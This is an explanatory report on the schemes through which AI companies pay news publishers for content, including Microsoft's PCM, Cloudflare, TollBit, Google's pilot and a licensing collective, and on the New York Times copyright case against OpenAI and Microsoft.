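PCM is one of several ways for publishers to sell articles to AI companies. On 2 November 2026 Prebid, an organisation known for open-source software that runs advertising auctions, published a guide to how AI companies pay. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the guide's four models. An AI company can pay for each page its crawler fetches, pay for each permitted use of a page, share part of its revenue, or sign a direct deal with the publisher.

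Payments to publishers vary widely. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, lets a site charge crawlers as little as $0.001 a page, while the biggest direct deals are worth up to $50 million a year. At Cloudflare's minimum price, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches to earn $50 million. Publishers keep the whole fee in a direct deal, but AI companies mostly offer these deals to the largest groups. Other publishers need an operator to find buyers and collect the money, and operators' terms differ considerably.

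### Amazon's planned marketplace

Amazon's planned marketplace is the scheme most like PCM. On 9 February 2026, six days after Microsoft's announcement, Perloff and Woo (2026) reported in *Amazon Discusses AI Content Marketplace With Publishers* that Amazon had told publishing executives about a marketplace where publishers could sell content to companies offering AI products. Their sources were two people who had spoken with Amazon about it.

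Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had also circulated slides before a conference the next day. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace* (2026), the slides grouped the marketplace with AWS's core AI tools, including Bedrock, which developers use to build applications on AI models. This suggests Amazon saw its cloud customers as the buyers, much as Kolar wants developers on Azure to use PCM's content.

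The reports included the sellers and likely buyers, but not what would trigger a payment, who would set the price or how much Amazon would keep. When an announcement seemed days away, Publishers Weekly noted that Amazon had told Reuters it had "nothing specific to share". The marketplace does not appear to have launched by early December, so it is best treated as a plan.

### Charging for each fetch

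TollBit was among the first companies to offer pay per crawl. It sends bots that visit a publisher's site to a gate, where they can pay the price the site has set or leave. The site earns money from the gate only when a bot pays. TollBit says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology, according to Pachal.

Cloudflare introduced its own version in July 2025. Its network handles about 20 per cent of the world's web traffic, according to a company estimate reported in SiliconANGLE's *AI game-changer?* (2025), so it could offer the feature to many sites without their installing anything. Each site sets its own price, which can vary by content. Cloudflare adds up a crawler's fetches, charges a single fee at the end of each day and pays the publisher. It doesn't disclose the share it keeps.

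Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays, and in November 2026 Prebid's guide still described pay per crawl as a closed beta. AWS similarly lets publishers charge per request through CloudFront, its network for delivering web pages. Buyers there pay in stablecoins, digital currencies that track the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar.

Publishers can check payments most easily under pay per crawl, because each charge matches a request in the site's own logs. A local paper billing for 8,000 fetches can count them itself. In PCM, the paper would have to rely on a count by Microsoft or by a buyer reporting to Microsoft.

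A publisher could charge more to cover the answers an AI company later draws from a stored copy, but it might then lose the sale to a company such as Exa. Exa sells developers the full text of pages it has crawled for $1 per 1,000 pages.

### Cloudflare's move to pay per use

In July 2026 Cloudflare began turning pay per crawl into Pay Per Use. In *Making AI search smarter*, Cloudflare's account of the change, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", partly because AI companies may crawl a page repeatedly without using it.

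One of the first two partners, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. The other is You.com, whose approach is for AI agents to buy a specific piece of premium content when they need it, with no commitment in advance.

Ceramic's rule is looser than the usual meaning of pay per use. Suppose an assistant searches Ceramic for news of the bridge, gets articles from ten newspapers, and bases its answer on one. If all ten have joined the scheme, all ten should earn something for appearing in the results, whereas a scheme that paid only for contributions to the answer would pay one. Publishers may well prefer Ceramic's rule, but each payment is likely to be smaller because a buyer would make many more of them.

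The change also affects who sets the price. Under pay per crawl, the publisher sets a price that AI companies must pay to crawl its site. Under Pay Per Use, according to Conroy, AI companies "can bring their payment models" and offer them to sites across Cloudflare's network. The buyer makes the first offer, which the publisher can refuse. Lara Cohen, a Cloudflare vice president, told Pachal that the company is working on a system that would alert publishers when a buyer wants their content and let them accept, decline or negotiate.

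Cloudflare is also developing a Monetization Gateway, which would let sites set their own rules and prices for AI agents while Cloudflare handles metering and payment. A publisher might eventually use the gateway to charge agents for individual articles and Pay Per Use to charge search companies for access to all its content.

Publishers in the Ceramic programme also get reports on the main queries that led to their content, the page and extract that appeared, and the average position in the results. These reports would help a local paper decide what to cover, which is why Kolar promised reports in PCM. They would be less useful for checking the paper's income, because the paper can't see Ceramic's searches in its own logs.

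Conroy describes Pay Per Use as an experiment and does not say what the rates are, how much has been paid so far or how much Cloudflare keeps. Pay Per Use is at about the stage PCM had reached in February, with two outside companies involved, but there is less detail about how well the articles performed.

### Google's payments for contribution

Google's AI contribution pilot has the pricing principle closest to Microsoft's. In September, Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google was paying websites whose content "significantly" contributes to its AI responses, including answers from its Gemini assistant and the AI Overviews that appear above ordinary search results.

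A site that joins can see its monthly earnings in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, and can leave at any time. The pilot includes many sites outside news and has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones.

Google's help pages define a contribution narrowly, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*. A page counts only if it helps shape the response while the model is writing it. A page earns nothing if it only confirms a fact or if Google links to it after the model has written the response.

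Suppose Gemini takes a bridge's reopening date from newspaper A, checks it against newspaper B and later adds a link to newspaper C. Only A can earn anything, and only if Google considers A's contribution significant. Readers would see C's name beside the answer and might reasonably assume Google had paid C.

Google is the only buyer, and it decides what counts as a contribution and how much to pay. There is no commission, but publishers can't tell how Google calculates their payments because it has not shown them a formula.

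About 100 publishers were receiving money by late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. The payments it found, as Rijo relays them, varied enormously:

| Participant | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| A publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| A publisher that joined later | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
| Several smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |

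The payments came to less than 0.1 per cent of advertising revenue for several small and mid-sized sites. A Search Engine Roundtable video recap gave that figure as the average for everyone in the pilot, which can't be right. If the early publisher's $1 million payment were 0.1 per cent of its advertising revenue, that revenue would be $1 billion, and the payment would hardly be the meaningful share of its income that The Information's sources described.

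Sites about niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Google may be paying more for material that is hard to replace, but publishers can't tell because payments also rise and fall from month to month without explanation.

Critics of the pilot told Davies and Guaglione that it looked more like a "legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payout. Several larger publishers have stayed out in the hope of a better offer. They may not have much leverage if, like People Inc., they can't leave Google's AI answers without also leaving its search results, because their articles may still appear in the answers even if they turn down the payment.

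In December 2025, Google announced a pilot with news publishers including Der Spiegel, El País and The Guardian, and said it was paying for "extended display rights" and for ways of delivering content, according to Press Gazette. The pilot builds on existing commercial partnerships, mostly under Google News Showcase, a programme that has paid news publishers at least $1 billion since 2020.

By October 2026, Google had acknowledged paying some news outlets for articles it could use "to develop new AI features", according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). This could mean training a model, or only testing how an assistant displays an article. The contribution pilot more clearly involves grounding, because Google pays for how a retrieved page affects a particular response.

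### A blanket fee for a collective

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard that lets publishers attach machine-readable licensing terms to their sites. The terms do not stop a crawler that ignores them, and a small site acting alone has little chance of collecting payment from a large AI company.

The organisation behind RSL therefore also licenses publishers' content collectively. It is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), and in November it announced Yahoo as its first licensee (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Publishers of any size can license content for Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine, and receive payment based on how Scout uses it.

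Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the collective. Doug Leeds, an ILC co-founder, would not disclose the amount but said it depends on the buyer's revenue, and that the percentage rises as the revenue grows. An invented example shows the effect of a rising percentage:

| Invented example | New AI product | Established AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 million | $100 million |
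| Percentage paid to the collective | 5% | 10% |
| Total fee | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Payment to a paper with one in 10,000 of the uses | $50 | $1,000 |

The established product earns ten times as much revenue but pays twenty times the fee, so a new company can afford to start, and publishers benefit if it succeeds. The figures assume that ILC divides the whole fee equally among uses, but its actual rules are probably more complex. Leeds compares the model to Spotify's but points out that "a song is a song", whereas online content varies much more. An answer may use one sentence of an article or most of it.

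A fee based on revenue would solve one of Kolar's problems with paying for value. In the earlier example, an AI builder charged a customer $20 a month but could owe publishers more than $40 for the answers. If the builder paid 10 per cent of its revenue instead, it would owe $2 however many difficult questions the customer asked. Publishers would then bear the uncertainty. The local paper's bridge investigation might be worth 80 cents to one user, but its payment would depend on how many other articles shared the $2.

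On the day of the Yahoo announcement, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. It based the estimate on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and on a model that incorporates scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve with more training data. The estimate therefore depends partly on how valuable articles are for training, so it is a poor guide to what Yahoo would pay to use them in search answers. No AI company is known to have agreed to pay a share that large.

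ILC has announced a licence with Yahoo, which is also the only outside buyer Microsoft has named for PCM. Microsoft has not announced a licence with Yahoo. Yahoo may use both services, since a company can take a blanket licence for everyday material and buy specialist articles separately.

### Microsoft's controls for websites

Microsoft is introducing its own way for publishers to state on their websites how its AI products may use their pages. On 30 October it announced three settings for Bing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule to opt out of AI*:

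| Setting | What the site can decide |
|---|---|
| AI Training | Whether its content may train models |
| AI Grounding | Whether its content may help generate AI answers |
| Limited Grounding | Whether to allow Microsoft's own AI products while refusing the grounding services it sells to other companies |

Microsoft says none of these choices will affect a site's traditional Bing rankings. Temporary grounding controls will apply from 15 December to sites that already use certain older restrictions, and Microsoft will follow the new preferences when crawling sites from 1 February 2027.

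Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have also agreed to support a shared signal that sites can put in their robots.txt files to say they don't want their content used for AI training. Google aims to support it in early 2027. The proposal is still a draft, and the companies haven't committed to a fixed definition of training.

The Bing settings let a publisher give or refuse permission, but unlike a licence, they don't let it set a price. They could still help a publisher sell through PCM. A local paper could refuse free grounding and then offer the same articles for payment, if it was willing to be left out of Copilot's ordinary answers in the meantime. Limited Grounding is a middle option that still lets Copilot use the articles for free but stops other companies from getting them through Microsoft's grounding services.

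### The same million fetches under three models

If AI companies fetch a publisher's pages a million times in a month and use 15 per cent of what they fetch, the share AirOps found for ChatGPT, that gives 150,000 uses. This assumes that every company pays and ignores the operator's share.

Pay per crawl earns the publisher $1,000 at Cloudflare's minimum price of $0.001. Payment per use earns it $750 at an assumed price of half a cent. An assumed flat fee of $2,000 a month pays more than either.

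The first two models pay the same when the price per use equals the price per fetch divided by the share of fetches that lead to a use:

$0.001 ÷ 0.15 = $0.0067

So the publisher needs about two-thirds of a cent per use to match what it earns from crawling. At one cent it would earn $1,500. If the share used were about half, as Ahrefs found, it would need only a fifth of a cent per use.

These figures assume a new fetch for each question, but many AI companies don't work that way. According to Conroy, Cloudflare's data suggests that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots is of pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare is running a research programme to help crawlers skip those visits, which would reduce websites' serving costs but also their income from pay per crawl. An AI company that stored the pages could answer all 150,000 questions from a thousand fetches.

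| Monthly result | New fetch for each question | Half the fetches skipped | Stored copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Pay per crawl at $0.001 | $1,000 | $500 | $1 |
| Pay per use at half a cent (assumed) | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| Flat fee (assumed) | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Price per use that matches pay per crawl | 0.67 cents | 0.33 cents | Less than 0.001 cents |

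The last column most closely matches how Copilot's ordinary web search works, because Bing answers from an index of stored pages. A publisher whose articles are in such an index would earn more from almost any price per use than from charging the crawler $0.001. The first column is closer to an agent that visits the site whenever someone asks it a question, and pay per crawl can be the better choice in that case.

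If a major story doubled the number of uses to 300,000, pay per use at half a cent would bring in $1,500, still less than the flat fee. Pay per use would earn the publisher more only above 400,000 uses a month. Many smaller publishers don't have this choice because nobody has offered them a flat fee.

### PCM beside the other schemes

PCM combines features that the other schemes have separately. Like Google's pilot, it pays publishers based on the value of their contribution, but Microsoft wants other companies to buy through it as well. Publishers can set terms of use, as they can with RSL, but they might not control the price as they do with TollBit. Microsoft is the only operator in the table that has promised not to take a share of transactions.

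| Scheme | Who sells | Who buys | What triggers payment | Who sets the price | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM | Publishers in the pilot, later any size | Copilot; others planned | Value added to an answer | Unsettled; Microsoft is testing models with publishers | A technology fee of undisclosed size |
| Amazon's planned marketplace | Publishers | Companies offering AI products | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
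| Google's contribution pilot | About 100 websites | Google | A significant contribution while the model writes | Google | No commission, as Google is the buyer |
| TollBit | More than 7,000 sites have its technology | Bots that agree to pay | A fetch | The site | Unclear |
| Cloudflare's pay per crawl | Sites on its network | Crawlers it has not named | A fetch | The site, from $0.001 | An undisclosed share |
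| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | Sites that opt in | Ceramic.ai and You.com | An appearance in search results, or the purchase of an item | The buyer proposes a payment model | Undisclosed |
| ILC, formerly RSL | Publishers in the collective | Yahoo | Use in AI search, paid from a blanket fee | A percentage of the buyer's revenue | Unclear |

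## Lawsuits, free scraping and who sets the price

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles without permission. The case matters to PCM because few companies will pay much for a licence to do what they can lawfully do for free. If the court decides that AI companies may ground answers in any article they can access, PCM can charge only for what a licence adds, such as access to paywalled articles. If it decides that they need permission, publishers without a paywall can also sell licences.

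### The claims against OpenAI and Microsoft

The case is before Judge Sidney Stein in federal court in Manhattan, alongside suits by the Daily News group of newspapers, Ziff Davis (which owns CNET and Mashable), the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Together the plaintiffs claim copyright in more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. They allege the companies infringed copyright by acquiring the articles, training models on them, grounding answers in them and reproducing them in answers.

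For now, the publishers are pursuing the claims about grounding and answers only against Microsoft, because the court has not yet decided whether to sanction OpenAI. These claims are the part of the case most closely related to PCM, which Microsoft operates.

OpenAI and Microsoft both rely on fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. OpenAI says its models learn patterns from articles and almost never repeat them. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word reproductions. Microsoft says Copilot rarely reproduces even a full sentence of a news article, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*.

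On 4 September 2026, all three sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), and appears not to have ruled by 5 December. Any trial would probably be in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

In August, Judge Stein dismissed claims by the Times and the Daily News group that the companies had materially contributed to infringement by their users, as Microsoft (2026) noted in a later filing. Under a recent Supreme Court decision, a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. The claims about the companies' own copying remain.

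US law usually sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work when the owner is eligible for statutory damages and chooses them. The publishers' experts say the companies used 6.3 million of the works in training, so the minimum would be about $4.7 billion if the publishers won on all of them. The publishers want the court to count each article as a work. If it counted each newspaper issue instead, the minimum for an issue with a hundred articles would be $750 instead of $75,000.

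The owners of nearly 400 local newspapers filed a separate suit in June 2026, accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of scraping articles to train ChatGPT and Copilot. Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, according to a Courthouse News report in Irish Sun's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*. The owners called the copying a "death knell" for local journalism.

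### The documents unsealed in September

On 17 September, the publishers refiled their main brief with most redactions lifted. The passage that attracted the most attention comes from an early 2023 memo by Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that Hecht called AI tools trained on news articles an astonishing theft. In the longer quotation in Pachal, however, Hecht predicts that millions of people "will soon consider" the "hoovering up" of their work to be a theft.

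*Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Hecht also wrote that a victory for fair use would make a mockery of the idea. This is embarrassing for Microsoft, but one employee's opinion doesn't bind the judge.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbots had substituted for going to the underlying source because they give people the information directly, which helps the publishers argue that AI harms their market. He also said that anyone who wants to use paywalled material should license it, which is the kind of deal PCM exists to arrange. He did not concede in either statement that Microsoft should pay for articles anyone can read for free. The publishers chose which parts of the testimony to quote, so the full transcript may be less favourable to them.

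The brief includes Microsoft's own data on click-through rates, the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click. For each publisher's sites, Microsoft compared the rate in ordinary Bing search with the rate in Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot.

| Publisher | How much lower the rate was in Bing Chat than in Bing search |
|---|---|
| The New York Times | 87–93% |
| Daily News group | 83–91% |
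| Ziff Davis | 51–94% |

The much-quoted 94 per cent figure is the largest difference for any site, one owned by Ziff Davis. It compares two products, so it does not mean that any publisher lost 94 per cent of its visitors.

The number of visits a publisher loses also depends on how many people would otherwise have searched. In a Microsoft survey, 37.2 per cent of Copilot respondents said they would have used conventional web search. Suppose a newspaper's link appears in 1,000 Copilot answers, and people would click the same link in Bing search one time in ten. If 372 of those answers replaced searches, the newspaper would lose about 37 clicks from Bing. If Copilot's click-through rate were 90 per cent lower than Bing's, it would send the newspaper 10 clicks, a net loss of 27. But if the rate were only 51 per cent lower, Copilot would send 49 clicks, a net gain of 12.

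This example assumes that people ask Copilot and Bing similar questions, which is doubtful. A study of Google's AI Overviews, described in ProMarket, avoids that problem by comparing a treatment group with a control group. It found that the overviews reduced clicks to other sites by 39.8 per cent. Google still shows ordinary links below its overviews, so a chatbot could plausibly reduce clicks even more.

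OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, however, analysed data on individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the plaintiffs' websites. This could be true even if few people click links in AI answers, because regular readers may go straight to the Times's home page.

Both sides paid for some of their evidence. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the plaintiffs withdrew a study in October after the court granted OpenAI's motion about their lawyers' undisclosed funding of it. Microsoft collected its click data for its own use, so that data is harder to dismiss as advocacy.

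### Why a ruling on training may not settle grounding

On 1 September, the US Justice Department told the court that training AI models on written works is fair use. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) calls training highly transformative, meaning that it uses the works for a new purpose. The department also argues that compulsory licensing could leave only the largest technology companies able to afford to build models. Its opinion doesn't bind Stein and covers only training. The department accepts that some answers may not be transformative if a model "reconstructs and disseminates an original copyrighted work".

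Courts judge each use of a work separately. The department cites the Supreme Court's ruling on television recordings, which allowed people to record programs for private viewing but warned that reselling the recordings might be different. Two California judges found in 2025 that training AI on books was fair use, but those rulings don't decide whether Copilot may use current newspaper articles to answer questions.

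A developer that trains a model on the local paper's bridge investigation uses the article to teach the model patterns in language. When Copilot bases an answer on the same article, it gives the findings to someone who wants to know about the bridge, which is much closer to the paper's reason for publishing them.

The publishers argue that both uses fail the test because they serve the original purpose of delivering news, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief in support of neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

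Pachal thinks the Justice Department's reservation comes close to describing AI search. That is probably too hopeful for publishers, because the department also argues that an answer that competes with an article for readers causes no relevant harm unless it copies protected parts of the article. Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, so Copilot can tell a driver in its own words that inspectors found two cracked beams. A detailed summary that follows the article's structure would be a harder case.

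Before the answer appears, Bing stores the article and the grounding system passes parts of it to the model. A court could decide that the answer is lawful but that Microsoft needed permission for one of the earlier copies. Microsoft has a useful precedent in the Google Books case, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books partly because its search tool showed readers only snippets.

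OpenAI and Microsoft also argue that publishers could have opted out. OpenAI disclosed the name of ChatGPT's browsing agent in March 2023 and said websites could block it with a robots.txt file. The Times did not impose a hard block until April 2024. OpenAI says it had an implied licence for pages it copied before publishers blocked it. Microsoft says publishers have "every ability to opt out of web grounding", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

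The publishers reply that copyright does not require owners to opt out, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. If Stein accepts the companies' argument, a local paper that has never edited its robots.txt file may have been letting AI companies use its articles for free. It would need to block free grounding before it could charge much for a licence.

Publishers would still have something to sell if courts ruled against them on both training and grounding. The Justice Department notes that they can license real-time and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use, and that some already do. Much of what Microsoft calls premium content is real-time or paywalled. But publishers that put most of their articles on the open web would be in a much weaker position, because their licences would offer little beyond cleaner text and faster corrections.

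### When an unlicensed copy is cheaper

Resold scraped content is a more immediate problem for publishers than the lawsuits. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape web pages in bulk and resell the content, so buyers can reject a publisher's price and get many of the same articles elsewhere. According to Pachal, the scrapers' customers include AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and even other publishers, and little of the money reaches the newsrooms that did the reporting.

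Suppose a travel app wants to use the bridge investigation in 1,000 answers. At a hypothetical price of one cent per use, a licence would cost $10. Exa charges a tenth of a cent for the text of a page, and the app may need to buy it only once if it can store the copy. In that case, the app would choose the licence only if it considered the licence worth almost $10 more than the copy.

Legal risk could make up the difference. If the app faced a 2 per cent chance of paying the $750 minimum for infringement, its expected cost would be $15, and the licence would be the better deal. That cost would be lower if the paper was unlikely to find out, and zero if a court ruled that grounding is fair use. A small paper that hasn't registered its copyright in time can't claim statutory damages, so it has less to threaten a buyer with than the Times does.

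Pachal cites a report by Matthew Scott Goldstein that estimates the market for scraped content at about $1 billion, 20 times the most that Meta reportedly pays News Corp in a year. The estimate suggests that many businesses will pay for web content, but publishers couldn't expect to collect all $1 billion. Resellers also charge for finding pages and turning them into usable text, and some of their customers would leave if prices rose to cover payments to publishers.

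The usual reply is that publishers can make unlicensed copying harder and riskier. People Inc. says that blocking bots helped it find buyers. But People Inc. has more staff and better-known brands than a local paper, and scrapers are adapting. DataDome, which sells bot protection, reports that scraping rose 185 per cent in a year.

Paywalls can also be bypassed. In their brief, the publishers quote an OpenAI researcher telling co-founder Greg Brockman about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). Brockman replied "ah nice", according to Pachal.

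Some publishers are now suing companies that supply scraped content. News Corp accuses Brave, which makes a web browser, of scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies, and a group of newspapers including the Times has also sued Brave, as Tobitt reports. Separately, a judge found it plausible that the AI search company Perplexity had conspired to get material from Reddit through third-party scrapers. The ruling lets Reddit's claim continue but does not decide whether it is true.

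A lawsuit can also lead to a sale. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. Some evidence therefore supports the reply, but it is mainly People Inc.'s own account, one settlement and several undecided cases. None of it shows that an ordinary local paper could raise its price by blocking bots.

### When one article is as good as another

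Stopping scrapers wouldn't help a publisher much if dozens of others sold the same information. Brian Morrissey, who writes the media newsletter The Rebooting, thinks this is why AI companies have been slow to build a market for content. Pachal uses enchiladas as an example. A publisher may have the best recipe in the world, but an AI system needs only one recipe. Competition between similar articles then pushes the price towards zero.

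OpenAI makes a version of this argument about training, writing in a statement about journalism that any single source, including the Times, "is not significant" among everything its models learn from. In court, the publishers say the companies' own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to learn to generalise, so the companies had no good reason to copy the articles. That may help the publishers win the case, but it gives them little support for charging a high training fee.

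A source that makes no difference to training can still be essential for grounding. If only the local paper has the inspection findings on a failed bridge, Copilot can't rely on other pages to explain why it failed. The study by Mobius and colleagues gives this point some support, since about half of the cited comments on the war had only one publisher. Some material is therefore hard to replace, although the study doesn't show what buyers would pay for it.

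Evidence on prices is weaker. Google's contribution pilot tends to pay more to sites about niche subjects, but Google hasn't explained why. Large licences such as News Corp's cover everything from exclusive investigations to stories that many other outlets have, so they don't set a separate price for either. Nadella's view that companies should license paywalled content is encouraging for specialist publishers, but he did not name a price.

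A paper may also lose its exclusive within an hour, because another website can lawfully report the cracked beams in its own words. Copilot can then get the fact from that site for free. The paper's best chance to charge for the finding is before rivals repeat it. Product tests, archives and regularly updated data are harder to copy this way because a buyer usually wants more than one fact from them.

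Publishers with similar articles might do better by negotiating together, because a buyer can do without any one of ten papers that have the same facts, but not without all ten. Rijo reports that Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, expects that a ruling requiring AI companies to pay would push publishers to negotiate collectively. However, a single free website with the same facts would undermine the group's price, and competitors that set prices together need to be careful about competition law.

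### Microsoft as operator, buyer and defendant

Microsoft runs PCM and is testing its pricing models. It also buys articles through PCM for Copilot, and it is fighting publishers in court over unlicensed copying. Low prices benefit Microsoft as a buyer and could also help it as a defendant, because courts can base actual damages on what a reasonable licence would have cost. If PCM's rates were low, Microsoft could use them to argue that its past copying caused little loss.

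Yet PCM could also hurt Microsoft's defence. David Buttle, the publishing consultant, says that AI companies' licensing deals with publishers, including Microsoft's, are evidence that a market for this content exists. If it does, the publishers can argue that a company that copies without paying deprives them of sales. Microsoft therefore has a legal reason to be careful how it describes what PCM's buyers are paying for.

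Microsoft's public and legal positions are already hard to reconcile. It told the court that there was "no evidence of market substitution" for the publishers' works, although Nadella testified that chatbots had substituted for visits to original sources. Microsoft's lawyers may mean only that Copilot's answers don't replace the articles' protected wording, but a publisher deciding whether to trust Microsoft's measure of value will still notice the difference between the two statements.

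Through Web IQ, Microsoft also sells developers passages from the open web, a cheaper alternative to licensed articles. When a free page answers a question well enough, developers have less reason to pay for a premium one. The publishers allege that Microsoft has done similar business before. According to PayAuthors, they claim Microsoft supplied OpenAI with its Bing index between 2019 and 2022, in an arrangement called Project Taxi. They say Microsoft later ran a crawler for OpenAI and told staff not to talk about it. The court has not ruled on these claims.

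The reply to this objection is Tim Frank's claim to Axios in April that Microsoft has no conflicting interests as a platform. Axios adds that Microsoft built its business mostly on selling software to companies, while Google earns money from free consumer products through advertising. Microsoft also plans to charge a low technology fee instead of a commission. These points suggest that Microsoft won't try to take a large share of each sale, but it still has an interest in low prices as a buyer and defendant.

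The documents unsealed in the Times case support Frank better. In one, Microsoft staff warned that the company's AI content strategy had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both its models and the web. If AI answers take readers away from publishers, and publishers then produce less, Copilot has less to draw on. Microsoft therefore has a commercial reason to keep journalism going. But it could do that by paying a few large publishers while offering the local paper very little.

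Frank's claim remains a statement of intent. A publisher could test it by comparing what Microsoft pays for an article with what an independent buyer pays for a similar use, but Copilot is still the only confirmed buyer in PCM.

Selling content to one AI company evidently doesn't prevent a publisher from suing another. USA TODAY Co. is a partner in PCM while suing OpenAI, and the Times licenses articles to Amazon while suing other AI companies. But before joining PCM, a publisher with a possible claim against Microsoft would need to check whether the contract releases the company from liability for past copying, because the claim could be worth more than the publisher would ever earn from the marketplace.
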